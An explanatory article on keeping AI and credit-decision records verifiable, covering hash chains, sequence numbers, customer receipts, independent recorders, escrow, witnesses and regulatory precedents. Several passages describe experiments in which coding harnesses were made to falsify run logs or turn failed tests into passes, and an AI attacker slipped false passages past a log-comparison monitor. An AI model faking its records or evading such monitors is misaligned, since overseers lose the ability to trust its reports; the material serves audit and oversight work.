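A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* using aider, a coding harness. A harness is the program that passes messages between a language model and its tools, and it usually also writes the record of the run. They added a hash chain to aider's record and then made aider falsify the record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced, and the chain verified in all 28.

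A system's own log can also mislead without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the saved records looked complete. Dai and colleagues also had a language model examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. Neither that model nor one from a second company found a framework that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

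Reading a record carefully is a weak substitute for verifying it. When the researchers made one alteration in each of 115 records, the AI reader that was best at telling altered records from originals noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Human readers, voting in groups of three, noticed 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

An operator can also keep two chains that begin with the same entries and later diverge, each valid on its own, and show one to the regulator and the other to a court. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) created such forks at ten positions in a log of 10,000 synthetic agent events. Hash chains and Merkle trees detected none of them. When the recorder also published the root of each batch on a public blockchain, comparison with the published roots exposed all ten. A witness can serve the same purpose as the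 blockchain.

The full recorder took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events, in batches of 100, would cost a projected $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not one of their goals, and they warn that nobody can trust entries written after an attacker takes full control of the machine to be true.

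A record can also be true but concern the wrong model. Suppose the lender gives an auditor complete and accurate test results for version 7 of its credit model while customers are getting version 8. The results have all five properties, but the auditor can't reliably use them to judge the decisions customers receive. Zhao asks for minimum evidence that the documented system is the deployed one: records of actual runs must identify the model, its tools and its controls, and those identifiers must match the versions in force. If the lender's software writes the identifiers, the auditor still has to trust the lender unless a secure enclave or a mathematical proof supports them.

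### Why signatures cannot settle completeness

Zhao proves that no number of signatures can show that a log is complete. Suppose the lender makes 2,700 decisions on March 3 and records them all. If it had instead made 2,701 and left out one unlawful refusal, it could hand over the same log, with the same signatures and the same root. Any method that reads only these must return the same result in both cases, so if it answers "complete" in the first, it will be wrong in the second. Depositing the root with an outsider doesn't help, because the missing decision never affected the root.

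The regulator therefore needs a record that the lender does not write and that would differ between the two cases. In an example Zhao constructed, an AI agent's signed log contains three emails with attachments to outside addresses, and every signature is valid. The company's mail gateway, which another team runs, recorded four. The auditor still cannot conclude that the agent sent the fourth, because a person may have used the same account. Zhao would report the question as undecidable and name the record that would settle it, such as the gateway's note of which program sent the message.

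There are four main ways to bring in such evidence or to make omissions harder. Each fails in different circumstances.

### Unbroken sequence numbers

If the lender's software numbers every decision, a log that goes from 4070 to 4072 has an obvious gap. Numbering exposes missing records only if the software assigns the number before anyone knows whether the decision is one the lender would want to hide, and if no decision can bypass the counter. It doesn't reveal records deleted from the end, since a log that stops at 4070 has no gap. A lender that controls the counter can also hide a gap by renumbering the log, unless outsiders hold some of the original numbers.

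Records can disappear from the end of a log by accident. A computer normally holds new data in memory before writing it to disk. If the system announces a decision before the write and then crashes, the decision has taken effect but its record is gone. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* treats this as an unavoidable choice between a fast answer and a record that survives a crash. The paper's system, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, returns a signed receipt with the decision's sequence number and a field showing whether the record has reached the disk. After a restart, the system accepts only an unbroken sequence of records numbered from 0 to N − 1.

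The table gives the results on one computer, an Apple M4 Pro, with four parallel workers and prompts of 2,048 bytes. Each figure is the median of 20 repetitions of 1,000 requests.

| When the system answers | Median wait | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| After checking the policy, with no record | 0.94 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| After writing a record that a crash could erase | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
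| After forcing the record onto disk | 16 milliseconds | about 242 |

Adding workers did not increase the last figure, because the system handles one record at a time to keep the numbers in order. At 242 records a second, the lender could record its whole year of decisions in about 70 minutes, so it has no practical reason to answer before the record is safe. A company whose agents take thousands of actions a second would need more machines or separate sequences to keep the guarantee.

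Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested whether this kind of guarantee holds when equipment fails. The system tested, Oathpost, decides whether an AI agent may make a tool call. It saves each decision to a hash chain before answering, and returns an error if it cannot. Shaw introduced 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, frozen programs, cut network connections and full storage, with five runs of each and five more without a fault. Each run lasted 75 seconds, at 30 requests a second.

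Clients sent 155,946 requests and received 125,112 decisions, each of which appeared in the chain exactly once. Shaw established this by comparing the chain with the clients' own notes of the decisions they received, since the chain alone would not have revealed a loss. To confirm that the comparison could detect one, Shaw set the database to confirm records before they reached the disk, then crashed it in five runs. Each run lost at least one decision that a client had already received, seven in total, but every chain still verified.

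The guarantee limits when and how fast an agent can work. The system returned an error for 29,166 requests, most of them during the faults, and an agent that obeys the rule strictly has to stop working at such times. One customer organisation could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second with acceptable delays on Shaw's laptop. The chain also listed decisions that nobody acted on, so an auditor who counts the entries as executed actions will get the wrong total. Another 287 requests had a record although the client never got an answer, and 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second limit at which the client software gives up.

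These tests assume an honest operator. Shaw notes that a dishonest one could delete the newest entries before a signed checkpoint covered them, and that up to several hundred entries were still uncovered at a time.

### Receipts held by customers

Shaw's comparison worked because the clients remembered what they had been told. A lender's customers can provide the same kind of check if the lender sends each of them a signed receipt with the decision's number, outcome and hash. The regulator collects some receipts and looks for the matching entries in the lender's log.

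Suppose the lender has omitted 1% of its decisions from the log, or 10,000 out of a million. If every applicant holds a receipt and the regulator picks n receipts at random, each has a 0.99 chance of matching an entry in the log. The chance of finding at least one gap is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 95% for 300 receipts. The size of the log hardly matters, so 300 receipts would also be enough for a lender that omitted 1% of ten million decisions.

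The method is much worse at finding rare omissions. If the lender has omitted 0.1% of its decisions, checking 300 receipts gives the regulator only a 26% chance of finding a gap, and it needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance. If the lender has omitted a single decision, 300 receipts will almost certainly miss it, and the regulator's best chance of learning about it is a complaint from that applicant.

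A checker needs fewer receipts if they know which records are likely to be missing. Suppose the lender refuses 400,000 applicants a year and all 10,000 omissions are refusals. The omission rate among refusals is then 2.5%, so about 120 receipts from refused applicants give the same 95% chance of finding at least one omission.

All these figures depend on random choice, and they don't hold if the lender knows who has receipts. Suppose receipts are in a phone app that reports each download to the lender, and only 400,000 of the million applicants download theirs. The lender can omit 10,000 decisions, all from the other 600,000 applicants, and the regulator could check every downloaded receipt without finding a gap. If the lender can only guess who has receipts, and 1,000 of the omitted decisions belong to people who do, a random sample of 300 receipts has about a 53% chance of exposing the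 omissions.

The lender should therefore have to send receipts to everyone without learning who kept them, and commit to its log before the regulator chooses the sample. It could still withhold receipts for decisions it plans to omit from the log. The regulator can guard against this by sampling applicants from a list the lender does not control and asking each for a receipt or a refusal letter.

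Another approach is to have the services an AI agent contacts sign the records. In Sello, a system Figuera (2026) proposes in *Notarized Agents*, each service signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a log. In the lender's case, a credit bureau could sign a receipt for every credit report the lender requests, and the lender could not forge one without the bureau's signing key. But Figuera distinguishes between each receipt being valid and the set being complete. An action that involves no outside service produces no receipt, services can collude with the operator, and services have little reason today to issue receipts.

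### Capture at a point the system cannot reach

An independent recorder can work without customers having to keep anything. Dai and colleagues placed one at two points that no harness can avoid. It logged every message between the harness and the model, every program the harness started, and every file it changed, in a ledger the harness could not write to. A network barrier kept the harness from reaching the model by another route. Software then checked the harness's own record against the ledger for both omissions and invented entries.

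In the most convincing test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before any of the 84 runs. They then altered copies of 66 records, and the comparison caught 64. It reported no invented material in the 84 originals, though it found SWE-agent's real omissions in 15 of them. In an earlier test, it also caught all 28 falsehoods that aider's hash chain had missed.

Recording only the messages would not be enough. In 14 further runs, the researchers set a harness to change any failed software test result to a pass before reporting it to the model, so any false result would also appear in the message log. Tests failed in 11 of these runs, and the log of programs exposed the change in all 11 because it recorded each test program's exit code.

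They also gave an AI attacker the comparison rules and asked it to add false passages that would escape detection. It succeeded 35 times by repeating a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. A one-line change limited each ledger entry to supporting one passage and stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

Whoever runs the recorder could rewrite the ledger, so the researchers looked for a copy outside their own control. The company that supplied the model had stored all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and its copies matched the ledger byte for byte. An operator that runs its own model has no outside supplier to provide this check. The experiments also covered only five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes. For the lender, the equivalent would be a recorder between its credit model and the systems that act on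 the model's decisions, run by someone the lender cannot instruct.

### Comparison with bills, traffic and computing power

Some totals already exist for other reasons, such as billing. Suppose the lender buys one credit report for each application. If the bureau billed the lender for 1,000,000 reports and the lender's log contains 990,000 decisions, the lender has to explain the other 10,000, some of which may be applications that people withdrew. Matching the two lists by application number is better than comparing totals, because a lender could otherwise hide 10,000 omissions by adding 10,000 invented entries. Network records allow a similar comparison, as with the mail gateway in Zhao's example.

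Computing power is a cruder measure, suited to large events such as training runs, because a single credit decision uses far too little of it to notice. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues studied how states could check one another's compliance with AI agreements. They favour checks on specialised chips, which are physical and so easier to control than data or algorithms. They think states cannot yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort.

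If both lists have gaps, their overlap can be used to estimate how many entries are missing from both. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose the lender's log and the bureau's list have 720 applications in common, while 180 appear only in the log and 80 only on the bureau's list. If the two lists lose entries independently, the estimated number missing from both is 180 × 80 / 720 = 20, and the estimated total is 1,000.

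Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed AI agents' sessions while repeatedly shutting down the software that forwarded their logs. On average, 6.8% of the actions in a run appeared in no log. Theodoro's method compared the surviving logs with the final state of the system the agents had changed, and gave a range that should contain the true number of actions 95% of the time. The range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, compared with 34 for a range based on gaps in sequence numbers and 10 when the method used only the agents' logs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs, mostly because of timing problems on the test laptop. If those runs count as failures, the result no longer clearly meets the 90% standard set in advance.

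The estimate depends on log losses being unrelated to what the final state shows. In simulations where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state, the range contained the true number only 19% of the time. The range was hardly any wider, and nothing in the output indicated the error. A lender that removes a decision from its log because it knows the bureau has no record of it would cause the same kind of error, so Theodoro's method is better suited to accidental losses than to concealment.

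### Whether integrity is worth having without truth

If the operator writes the record, a hash preserves false entries as reliably as true ones. A sceptic could conclude that proving a record is unaltered is worthless when its contents may be false, or even harmful, because verification makes the record look more trustworthy than it is. People and machines may give such records too much credit. The AI readers that Dai and colleagues tested overstated the share of their evidence that had independent support by 18 to 55 percentage points.

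Operators often record the truth before they have a reason to lie. The lender's software recorded the true score of 612 because nobody had noticed the fault yet, and the motive to write 588 came later. A commitment made that night would have exposed any later change to the score, even if nobody at the lender was especially honest.

An early commitment is also useful when the record is false. Suppose the software had recorded a score of 588 from the start, but the applicant's refusal letter said 612. The lender has to defend a score it chose before knowing what other evidence existed, whereas without the commitment it could wait to see the letter and then produce a matching record and a new explanation for the refusal. The contradiction doesn't establish which score is right, but it gives the regulator a specific question and a reason to demand the data behind the score.

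In Zhao's analysis, one authenticated exception is enough to contradict a statement about all of an operator's actions, but supporting the statement requires evidence about every action in scope. If the lender claims to approve everyone who scores 600 or more, one authenticated record of a refusal at 612 disproves the claim, even if half the log is missing.

This reply to the sceptic holds only if someone has something to compare with the record. If the lender's software wrote 588 from the start and the letter gave no score, the false entry would pass every check on the log. The regulator would have to test the credit model itself to find the fault.

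## Depositing evidence with a neutral holder

The lender could change a score from 612 to 588 because nobody outside the company had anything to compare it with. An escrowed attestation, which is a signed statement about a record, a model or a computation, provides that comparison. The operator deposits it with an escrow agent, who releases it on conditions set in advance. On the night of March 3, the lender might sign a statement that its system recorded 2,700 credit decisions that day, attach the root of the day's Merkle tree, and send both to an agent. The lender might also deposit the hash of a model file on the day the model is released, with a signed statement of the model's test scores.

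### What the operator deposits

An operator can deposit commitments, encrypted records or decryption keys. The choice determines what the holder could leak and what survives if the operator destroys its own files.

| Deposit | What the holder learns | What a regulator can check later | If the operator destroys its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments only | When the operator made deposits, and how many records it declared | Whether a record the operator produces has changed since the deposit | The content is gone, but the commitment shows that the operator declared something |
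| Encrypted records | The timing, number and size of the files | The content of the records, if someone supplies the key | The records survive, but only for someone with the key |
| Decryption keys | Nothing about the records, unless it also gets the encrypted files | The content of the records, if someone kept the encrypted files | The keys are useless unless another party has the encrypted files |

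Commitments are the smallest deposit. A root is 32 bytes, so a year of nightly roots takes less than 12 kilobytes. If each credit record takes 2 kilobytes, a year's million encrypted records take about 2 gigabytes, and a separate 32-byte key for each decision adds up to 32 megabytes. All of these are cheap to store, so an operator that deposits only commitments is more likely worried about secrecy than cost.

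A commitment cannot replace the record behind it. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that publishing a root does not make the record, its Merkle proof or its decryption key available, so the parties have to arrange access separately. If the lender erased decision 4071, the regulator could hold the genuine root for March 3 and still be unable to find out that decision's score. It would know only that the lender once declared 2,700 decisions and can now produce 2,699.

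An encrypted file's size can reveal information about its contents. Kao notes that in medical settings, a larger log entry may correspond to a scan or a long clinical note. If the lender's refusals come with a paragraph of reasons and its approvals do not, the holder could use file size to count the refusals. The lender can prevent this by padding every file to the same length.

The holder also cannot tell whether an encrypted file contains the right records, or any records at all, because encrypted records look like random bytes. The regulator should therefore pick a few decisions at random soon after a deposit and check that each file decrypts to a record that matches the deposited root. Otherwise, a useless deposit may go unnoticed until a dispute arises.

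Separate keys let an operator disclose some records without the rest. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built uses a master secret to derive a key for each batch of events, then uses the batch key to derive a key for each event. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and cannot work out the others. But anyone who obtains the batch key, for instance by subpoena, can read the whole batch, so Bindschaedler and colleagues claim selective disclosure only for audits in which the operator cooperates. If the operator deposits the batch keys with a neutral holder, the regulator no longer needs that cooperation, but the holder can read every record whose encrypted file it obtains.

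### From a loan decision to a checked record

Suppose the lender deposits its commitments, encrypted records and keys with three different agents. Decision 4071 goes through eight steps:

1. **Record.** The lender's software writes down the refusal, the score of 612, the model version, the time and a long random number.
2. **Hash.** The software hashes the record and then encrypts it.
3. **Build the tree.** At midnight, it combines the day's 2,700 hashes into a Merkle tree and hashes the root together with the previous night's value.
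4. **Sign.** It signs the result, along with the date and the number of decisions.
5. **Deposit.** By 1 a.m. it sends each agent its part. The agent that holds the commitments adds the time from its own clock and returns a receipt.
6. **Countersign.** Witnesses check that the new value builds on the one they signed the night before, and add their signatures.
7. **Release.** On November 3 the regulator makes a written demand, which is one of the triggers in the escrow agreement, and the agents hand over the root, the encrypted record and its key.
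8. **Check.** The regulator decrypts the record, hashes it, combines the result with the hashes in the Merkle proof and compares the outcome with the deposited root.

The decrypted record has a score of 612, whatever the lender's database now contains. A deposit of commitments alone would have exposed the edit but not the true score.

The third step protects against missing nights. Bindschaedler and colleagues write the nightly value as Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁), where Mₜ is the Merkle root for period t and Rₜ₋₁ is the previous value. If somebody removes a whole period from the log, the next value no longer matches the values before it.

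The Merkle proof in the last step needs log₂ n hashes, rounded up, for a tree of n records. If a single tree covered the lender's whole year of about a million records, the proof would need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. With nightly trees, the regulator already has the root for March 3, and the proof needs only 12 hashes, or 384 bytes, to place one decision among 2,700. A lender with ten million decisions a year would need 24 hashes for a yearly tree.

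### Different logs for different people

Suppose the lender already knows about the software fault on March 3 and keeps two logs for that day, which differ only in the score for decision 4071. It deposits the root of the log that shows 588, and months later gives the applicant's lawyer a signed root from the log that shows 612. The regulator and the lawyer can discover the trick only by comparing roots, and neither has a particular reason to do so. A dishonest escrow agent could do the same by keeping two versions of its own log.

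Witnesses perform the comparison routinely. Each witness stores the last root it signed, and signs a new one only after receiving proof that the new log extends the old one. The witness doesn't need to see any records. The regulator, the lawyer and everyone else then reject any root without enough witness signatures.

The number of signatures required determines how many witnesses the lender would have to corrupt to get two conflicting roots signed. If there are n witnesses and each root needs k signatures, any two sets of signers have at least 2k − n witnesses in common, and all of those witnesses would have to sign both roots. With five witnesses, at least three would have to cheat if four signatures are required, but one could be enough if three are required. However, requiring four signatures means that the lender cannot complete a deposit when two witnesses are offline.

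The best-known system of public logs is Certificate Transparency, which covers the certificates that browsers use to tell a real website from an impostor. Certificate authorities, which issue the certificates, submit each one to at least one log and receive a signed timestamp. Chrome and Safari reject certificates without these timestamps, so authorities have a strong reason to take part. A website's owner can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

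A lender's log would lack some of these advantages. It cannot be public, because it concerns people's finances, so applicants could look up only the decisions on their own applications. Browsers also don't check refusal letters for receipts, so a regulator would have to require receipts and penalise lenders that don't issue them.

The IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, which became a proposed internet standard in June 2026, generalises the design of Certificate Transparency. It is usually called SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which checks the signature, applies its registration policy, adds the statement to a log and returns a receipt. The service must register the statement before releasing the receipt. Anyone who has the service's public key can check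 a receipt offline.

The log must be append-only, and everyone with access must see the same entries in the same order. It must also contain enough information for an auditor to repeat the checks the service made at registration. The service must register its own policies in the log, so it cannot loosen its admission rules without the log showing the change. An issuer can keep sensitive material itself, as the lender would, and sign a statement about the material's hash. It can also register the same statement with several services and attach all their receipts.

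The IETF wrote SCITT for software supply chains, where a typical statement lists a program's components or reports the result of a security scan. Kamimura applies it to AI decision records and also addresses the risk that a transparency service might rebuild its entire log with altered content. To guard against this, the service would periodically publish its roots in places it doesn't control, such as a public blockchain, a timestamping service or a Certificate Transparency log.

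Bindschaedler and colleagues compared five ways to anchor a log and concluded that a public blockchain is justified when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on a neutral intermediary. A lender and its regulator can agree on one, so a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for them.

### Splitting a key among several holders

An agent that holds the only copy of a key can lose it or give it to someone who shouldn't have it. Threshold key-sharing reduces both risks. The operator divides the key into shares and sets how many are needed to rebuild it. Any smaller number reveals nothing about the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

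Suppose the key is the number 42, and the lender wants any two of three holders to be able to recover it. The lender picks a secret random number, say 17, and computes 42 + 17x for x = 1, 2 and 3. It gives the first share, 59, to a bank, the second, 76, to a university, and the third, 93, to a notary. If the bank and the notary combine their shares, they can see a rise of 34 over two steps, or 17 per step. Subtracting 17 from 59 gives the key, 42. The university alone knows only that 76 is the key plus twice an unknown number.

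In this simplified version, the university could still work out that the key is even. Real systems prevent such leaks by doing the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which leaves every possible key equally likely. To require three holders instead of two, the lender adds a second random number multiplied by x².

The table shows how the threshold affects the two risks. It assumes that each holder has a 5% chance of being unavailable when the regulator needs the key and a 5% chance of being willing to leak its share, and that the holders are independent of one another.

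| Arrangement | Chance that the key is unavailable | Chance that the key leaks |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Any 2 of 3 holders | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Any 3 of 5 holders | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All 5 of 5 holders | 23% | 0.00003% |

Requiring all five holders makes a leak almost impossible, but the regulator would fail to get the key nearly a quarter of the time. The most important assumption is that the holders act independently. If the five holders are law firms that all depend on the lender for business, the real figures could be close to those for a single holder.

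The lender could also hand out shares that do not combine into a key, or that rebuild the wrong one. When the regulator tests a sample of deposited records, it should therefore open them with keys the holders have rebuilt from their shares, not with keys the lender supplies.

### US broker-dealers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has regulated outside access to records for decades. Its Rule 17a-4 applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. A broker-dealer stores its own records or pays another company to store them. Until 2023, a firm that kept records only in electronic form also needed an independent third party that could download them. The third party filed a written promise with the firm's supervisor, usually the industry's self-regulatory body FINRA, to give regulators the records if the firm did not.

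The old rule also had an actual escrow option, which FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022) lists among the provisions the SEC abolished. Firms had to either give regulators, on request, the information needed to access their stored records or place file formats, source code and documentation in escrow. The deposit helped regulators read the records but did not contain them. Nobody commented when the SEC proposed to drop this option, according to its explanation of the amendments in the Federal Register (2022).

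The third-party undertaking caused more argument. Critics had told the SEC that the undertaking was outdated and that giving an outsider access to client information "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats". The SEC proposed that a senior officer of the firm sign it instead. NCC Group, a security company, objected that an independent route to the records gives firms a reason to cooperate from the outset. 17a-4, LLC, which sells the service, also objected, saying that its regular meetings with clients' compliance and IT staff were valuable in themselves. The SEC eventually let each firm choose between an unaffiliated third party and one of its own executives.

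The current rule in the eCFR, the US government's online collection of federal regulations, requires the signer to step in if the firm has had reasonable notice and has failed to download a record, even if the firm doesn't consent. An executive who signs may appoint up to two officers and three specialists from the firm's staff to help, but remains responsible.

An executive's promise to produce records helps when a firm is disorganised or has lost the one employee who understood the archive. It offers little protection against a firm that wants to hide a record, because the executive is part of the firm's senior management. If a broker-dealer relies on such a promise, no outsider can access its records independently unless it stores them with a company that can read them.

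Companies that store records for broker-dealers make a separate promise to the SEC. In the traditional version, they promise to hand over true and complete copies. The law firm Dechert's client note *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022) explains that broker-dealers had trouble getting this promise from cloud companies, because the broker-dealers often controlled access to their own files. The SEC therefore added a weaker version, in which the storage company promises to help within its ability and not to obstruct the SEC or a trustee liquidating the broker-dealer. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) adds that a broker-dealer cannot use this version if it must first ask the storage company to transfer or decrypt the records.

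An escrow agreement for AI records would need to make the same distinction. An agent can promise to produce readable records only if it can decrypt them. Without the keys, it can promise only to pass on the encrypted files.

The amended rule also lets firms use an audit trail instead of storage that nobody can overwrite. The trail must show every change and deletion, with the time and, where applicable, the person responsible, and it must allow the firm to recreate the original. An employee who changed 612 to 588 in such a system would leave evidence. But the firm runs the system, and the rule does not require the firm to deposit a hash anywhere else.

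There appears to be no public case in which a third party used its access to produce records that a broker-dealer was withholding, so nobody knows how well the undertaking works against a dishonest firm. The SEC has also imposed large penalties on firms for not keeping records in the first place. In December 2021, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $125 million because its staff had discussed business on personal devices, including by text message and WhatsApp, and the firm had not kept the messages. A third party with full access to the firm's archive could not have produced them.

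### Online gambling in Denmark

Denmark's gambling regulator collects evidence from operators continuously and remotely, without a neutral holder. Each online casino or betting company keeps a data store called SAFE. Under the Danish Ministry of Taxation's *Instructions for technical requirements* (2012), the company writes its data in 18 fixed formats, packs it into zip files each holding at most one day's data, and places the files in SAFE for the regulator to collect. The regulator does not get access to the company's database. While customers are betting, the company must store new transactions at least every five minutes.

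The company fetches a "tamper token" from the regulator's web service, uses it to seal each file, and later closes the token. The seal uses a message authentication code, a kind of fingerprint that depends on both the data and a secret key. A token expires after 24 hours. The company also files a report at the end of each day.

The system is still in use. The Danish Gambling Authority (2025) updated the encryption that companies must use for connections to SAFE and to the token service. According to its *Information regarding SAFE* for applicants, the authority normally expects one SAFE per company, which the company opens to the regulator's internet addresses. Its certification programme defines a log as data that nobody can manipulate once recorded. To correct an entry, the company has to add a new one.

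Once the regulator has collected a file, the company gains nothing by altering its own copy. If the lender worked this way, each five-minute file would contain about nine decisions, and an employee who wanted to change one would have minutes to do it instead of most of a day. The seal does not show that a file is complete, because a company can leave out a bet before sealing the file.

Companies have a strong incentive to comply because their licences depend on it. When Denmark changed its data formats in June 2012, the ministry warned that companies failing to submit records in the new version might not have their one-year licences converted into five-year ones. The technical rules do not show whether a seal has ever exposed a falsified record.

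### Late deposits and vetoes

A missed deadline gives the operator more time to change a record without being caught. The operator can nearly always blame a technical fault, sometimes truthfully. During the 2012 format change, the Danish ministry let companies keep tokens open past their official expiry, ideally only until June 3 and at the latest until June 8.

The consequences of a late deposit should therefore not depend on proving bad intent. The escrow agent can report every missed deadline to the regulator the next morning, and the regulator can treat that day's records as uncommitted until other evidence supports them. An operator might also send a second, different root for a day already covered. For blockchain deposits, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend accepting the earlier root and treating the later one as evidence of misbehaviour, and an escrow agent can apply the same rule.

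If an agreement lets the agent release a deposit only with the operator's consent, the operator could block the release in the disputes where the regulator needs it. A better agreement names triggers that someone other than the operator can establish, such as a regulator's written demand, a court order, a missed deposit or the operator's insolvency. The SEC's trigger, a failure to produce the record after reasonable notice, also doesn't require the firm's consent.

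Operators may reasonably fear that a regulator will demand everything and look for problems afterwards. Using a separate key for each record reduces this risk, because the agent can release one record, such as that of decision 4071, without releasing the others. The agreement can also give the operator a few days' notice so it can ask a court to stop the release. If the court does not intervene, the agent releases the record on the stated date.

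### When the holder fails

An agent that depends on the operator's fees might accept a backdated root or overlook a missed deadline. Witnesses make backdating difficult because they would have to take part in it, and an operator that deposits evidence with two agents would have to influence both. SCITT lets an operator register its statements with several services with little extra effort.

An agent can also go out of business. Anyone with its public key can still check its old receipts offline, but someone who acquires its signing key in the bankruptcy could issue new receipts with old dates. Before closing, the agent should publish its final root and have the witnesses countersign it, so that everyone can reject any receipt inconsistent with that root. Encrypted records need a second copy elsewhere, since a receipt cannot restore a lost file. If the operator fails instead, the agent may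 stop getting paid and delete the deposit, so the operator should pay for the whole retention period in advance.

Large deposits also attract thieves. Stolen commitments are of almost no use to a thief, and encrypted files are unreadable without their keys. The risk is serious when one agent holds both the encrypted files and the keys, which is a strong reason to use separate agents or to split the keys. Even then, a thief could keep the encrypted files for years, hoping that someone breaks the encryption.

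Signatures can also become less secure over time. For records that must remain verifiable for decades, Kamimura suggests considering signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers, for which the US standards agency NIST published standards in August 2024. Even if somebody eventually learns to forge the lender's signature, a root that the agent has held since March 3 will still be good evidence, because the agent knows when it arrived.

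### Erasing a record without breaking the log

European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, which seems incompatible with a deposit that nobody can alter. The right has exceptions, including for data that a company is legally required to keep or needs for legal claims. The lender can refuse to erase the record of decision 4071 while an exception applies, but after that it needs a way to erase it.

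The lender can comply if the permanent log never contains personal data. When deletion is due, the lender deletes the record and the random number added before hashing, and the agents delete the encrypted file and its key. The hash stays in the tree, so every other record from March 3 still passes its check. Without the random number, nobody can test guesses about the applicant's score against the hash. Whether the remaining hash legally counts as personal data may depend on whether anyone still has the means to link it to a person.

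Each record in an encrypted deposit needs its own key so that the agents can make a single record unreadable by destroying its key. If one key covered all of March 3, destroying it would also make the other 2,699 decisions unreadable. Splitting each key among several holders adds work, because more than one of them has to act. If any three of five holders can rebuild a key, at least three must destroy their shares, including any backups, before recovery becomes impossible.

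A dishonest lender could also use the right to erasure as an excuse, deleting an embarrassing refusal and telling the regulator that the applicant had requested the deletion. To prevent this, the lender should record each erasure as a new entry in the log, with the decision number, the date and the legal ground, and deposit that entry like any other. The regulator can then ask to see the applicant's request, and a sudden rise in erasures among refused applicants would give it a reason to investigate.

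## Verification keys held by auditors and regulators

The lender signs each record before handing it over, and the regulator uses a verification key to check the signature on its own laptop. Unlike escrow, this doesn't require an agent to keep a deposit safe for years. The reliability of the check depends on who holds the signing key and who holds the verification key.

### Keys that sign, check and decrypt

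An auditor who "has the keys" could have any of four things.

| Key | What its holder can do | What its holder cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Create signatures that everyone will attribute to the lender | Read encrypted records |
| Verification key | Check whether the matching signing key made a signature | Create a signature or read encrypted records |
| Decryption key | Read encrypted records | Show who wrote them |
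| Shared secret key | Check the code attached to a record, and create a valid code for any other record | Prove to an outsider which holder created a code |

A verification key can't be used to forge signatures, so the lender can publish it on its website, but a leaked decryption key would expose applicants' finances. The lender should use separate key pairs for signing and encryption. It may one day have to give a decryption key to an escrow agent or a court, and if the same key were also used for signing, the recipient could sign records as the lender.

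### A dispute that a shared secret cannot settle

A shared secret key is the simpler way to protect a message. In a poster on inspections under the nuclear test-ban treaty, Mukhortova compares digital signatures with the usual shared-key method, HMAC. HMAC mixes the key K into the message M, hashes the result, then mixes in the key again and hashes once more:

HMAC(M) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ M))

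Here ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and opad and ipad are fixed strings that make the two rounds different. Anyone who has K can repeat the calculation to check whether the code matches, and can also calculate the code for a different message.

Suppose the lender and its auditor share a key, and the lender sends the auditor every decision with its code. The auditor shows a court a record of decision 4071 with a score of 612 and a valid code. The lender produces a record of the same decision with a score of 588, also with a valid code, and accuses the auditor of inventing the first. The court can get the key from either of them and confirm both codes, but it cannot tell who made which, so the auditor cannot prove it is telling the truth, even though it is. The seals on Danish gambling files have the same weakness, because the company and the regulator must both be able to compute the code.

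Suppose the lender signs its records and the auditor has only the verification key. The auditor's copy, which shows 612, carries a valid signature that the auditor could not have made. Either the lender signed it or someone else had the lender's signing key. If the lender also signs the version showing 588, the court knows that the lender's own records conflict.

Speed is a weak reason to prefer the shared key. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* reports that checking a signature took about 26 microseconds in tests, so a regulator could check a million signatures in under half a minute.

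The lender's only remaining defence is to claim that a thief used its signing key. Governments argued over this possibility decades ago.

### Sensors on the other side's soil

To detect secret nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union considered placing seismometers on each other's territory. The country being monitored, called the host, would control the ground around the sensor and the lines leading out of it. It would also have a motive to replace the recording of an explosion with one that showed none. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent nearly two decades developing a solution. Gustavus Simmons, who led cryptographic work there, described it in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988).

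Protecting the sensor itself was fairly easy. Engineers would seal it in a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete, and anyone who tried to dig it out would show up on the seismometer. Simmons concentrated on the data, and assumed that both sides would cheat if they could. The requirements looked irreconcilable:

- The monitor, the country receiving the data, had to be able to detect any message that the host had forged, altered or sent twice.
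- The host had to be able to read every message, because a sealed foreign box on its soil might otherwise report more than the treaty allowed.
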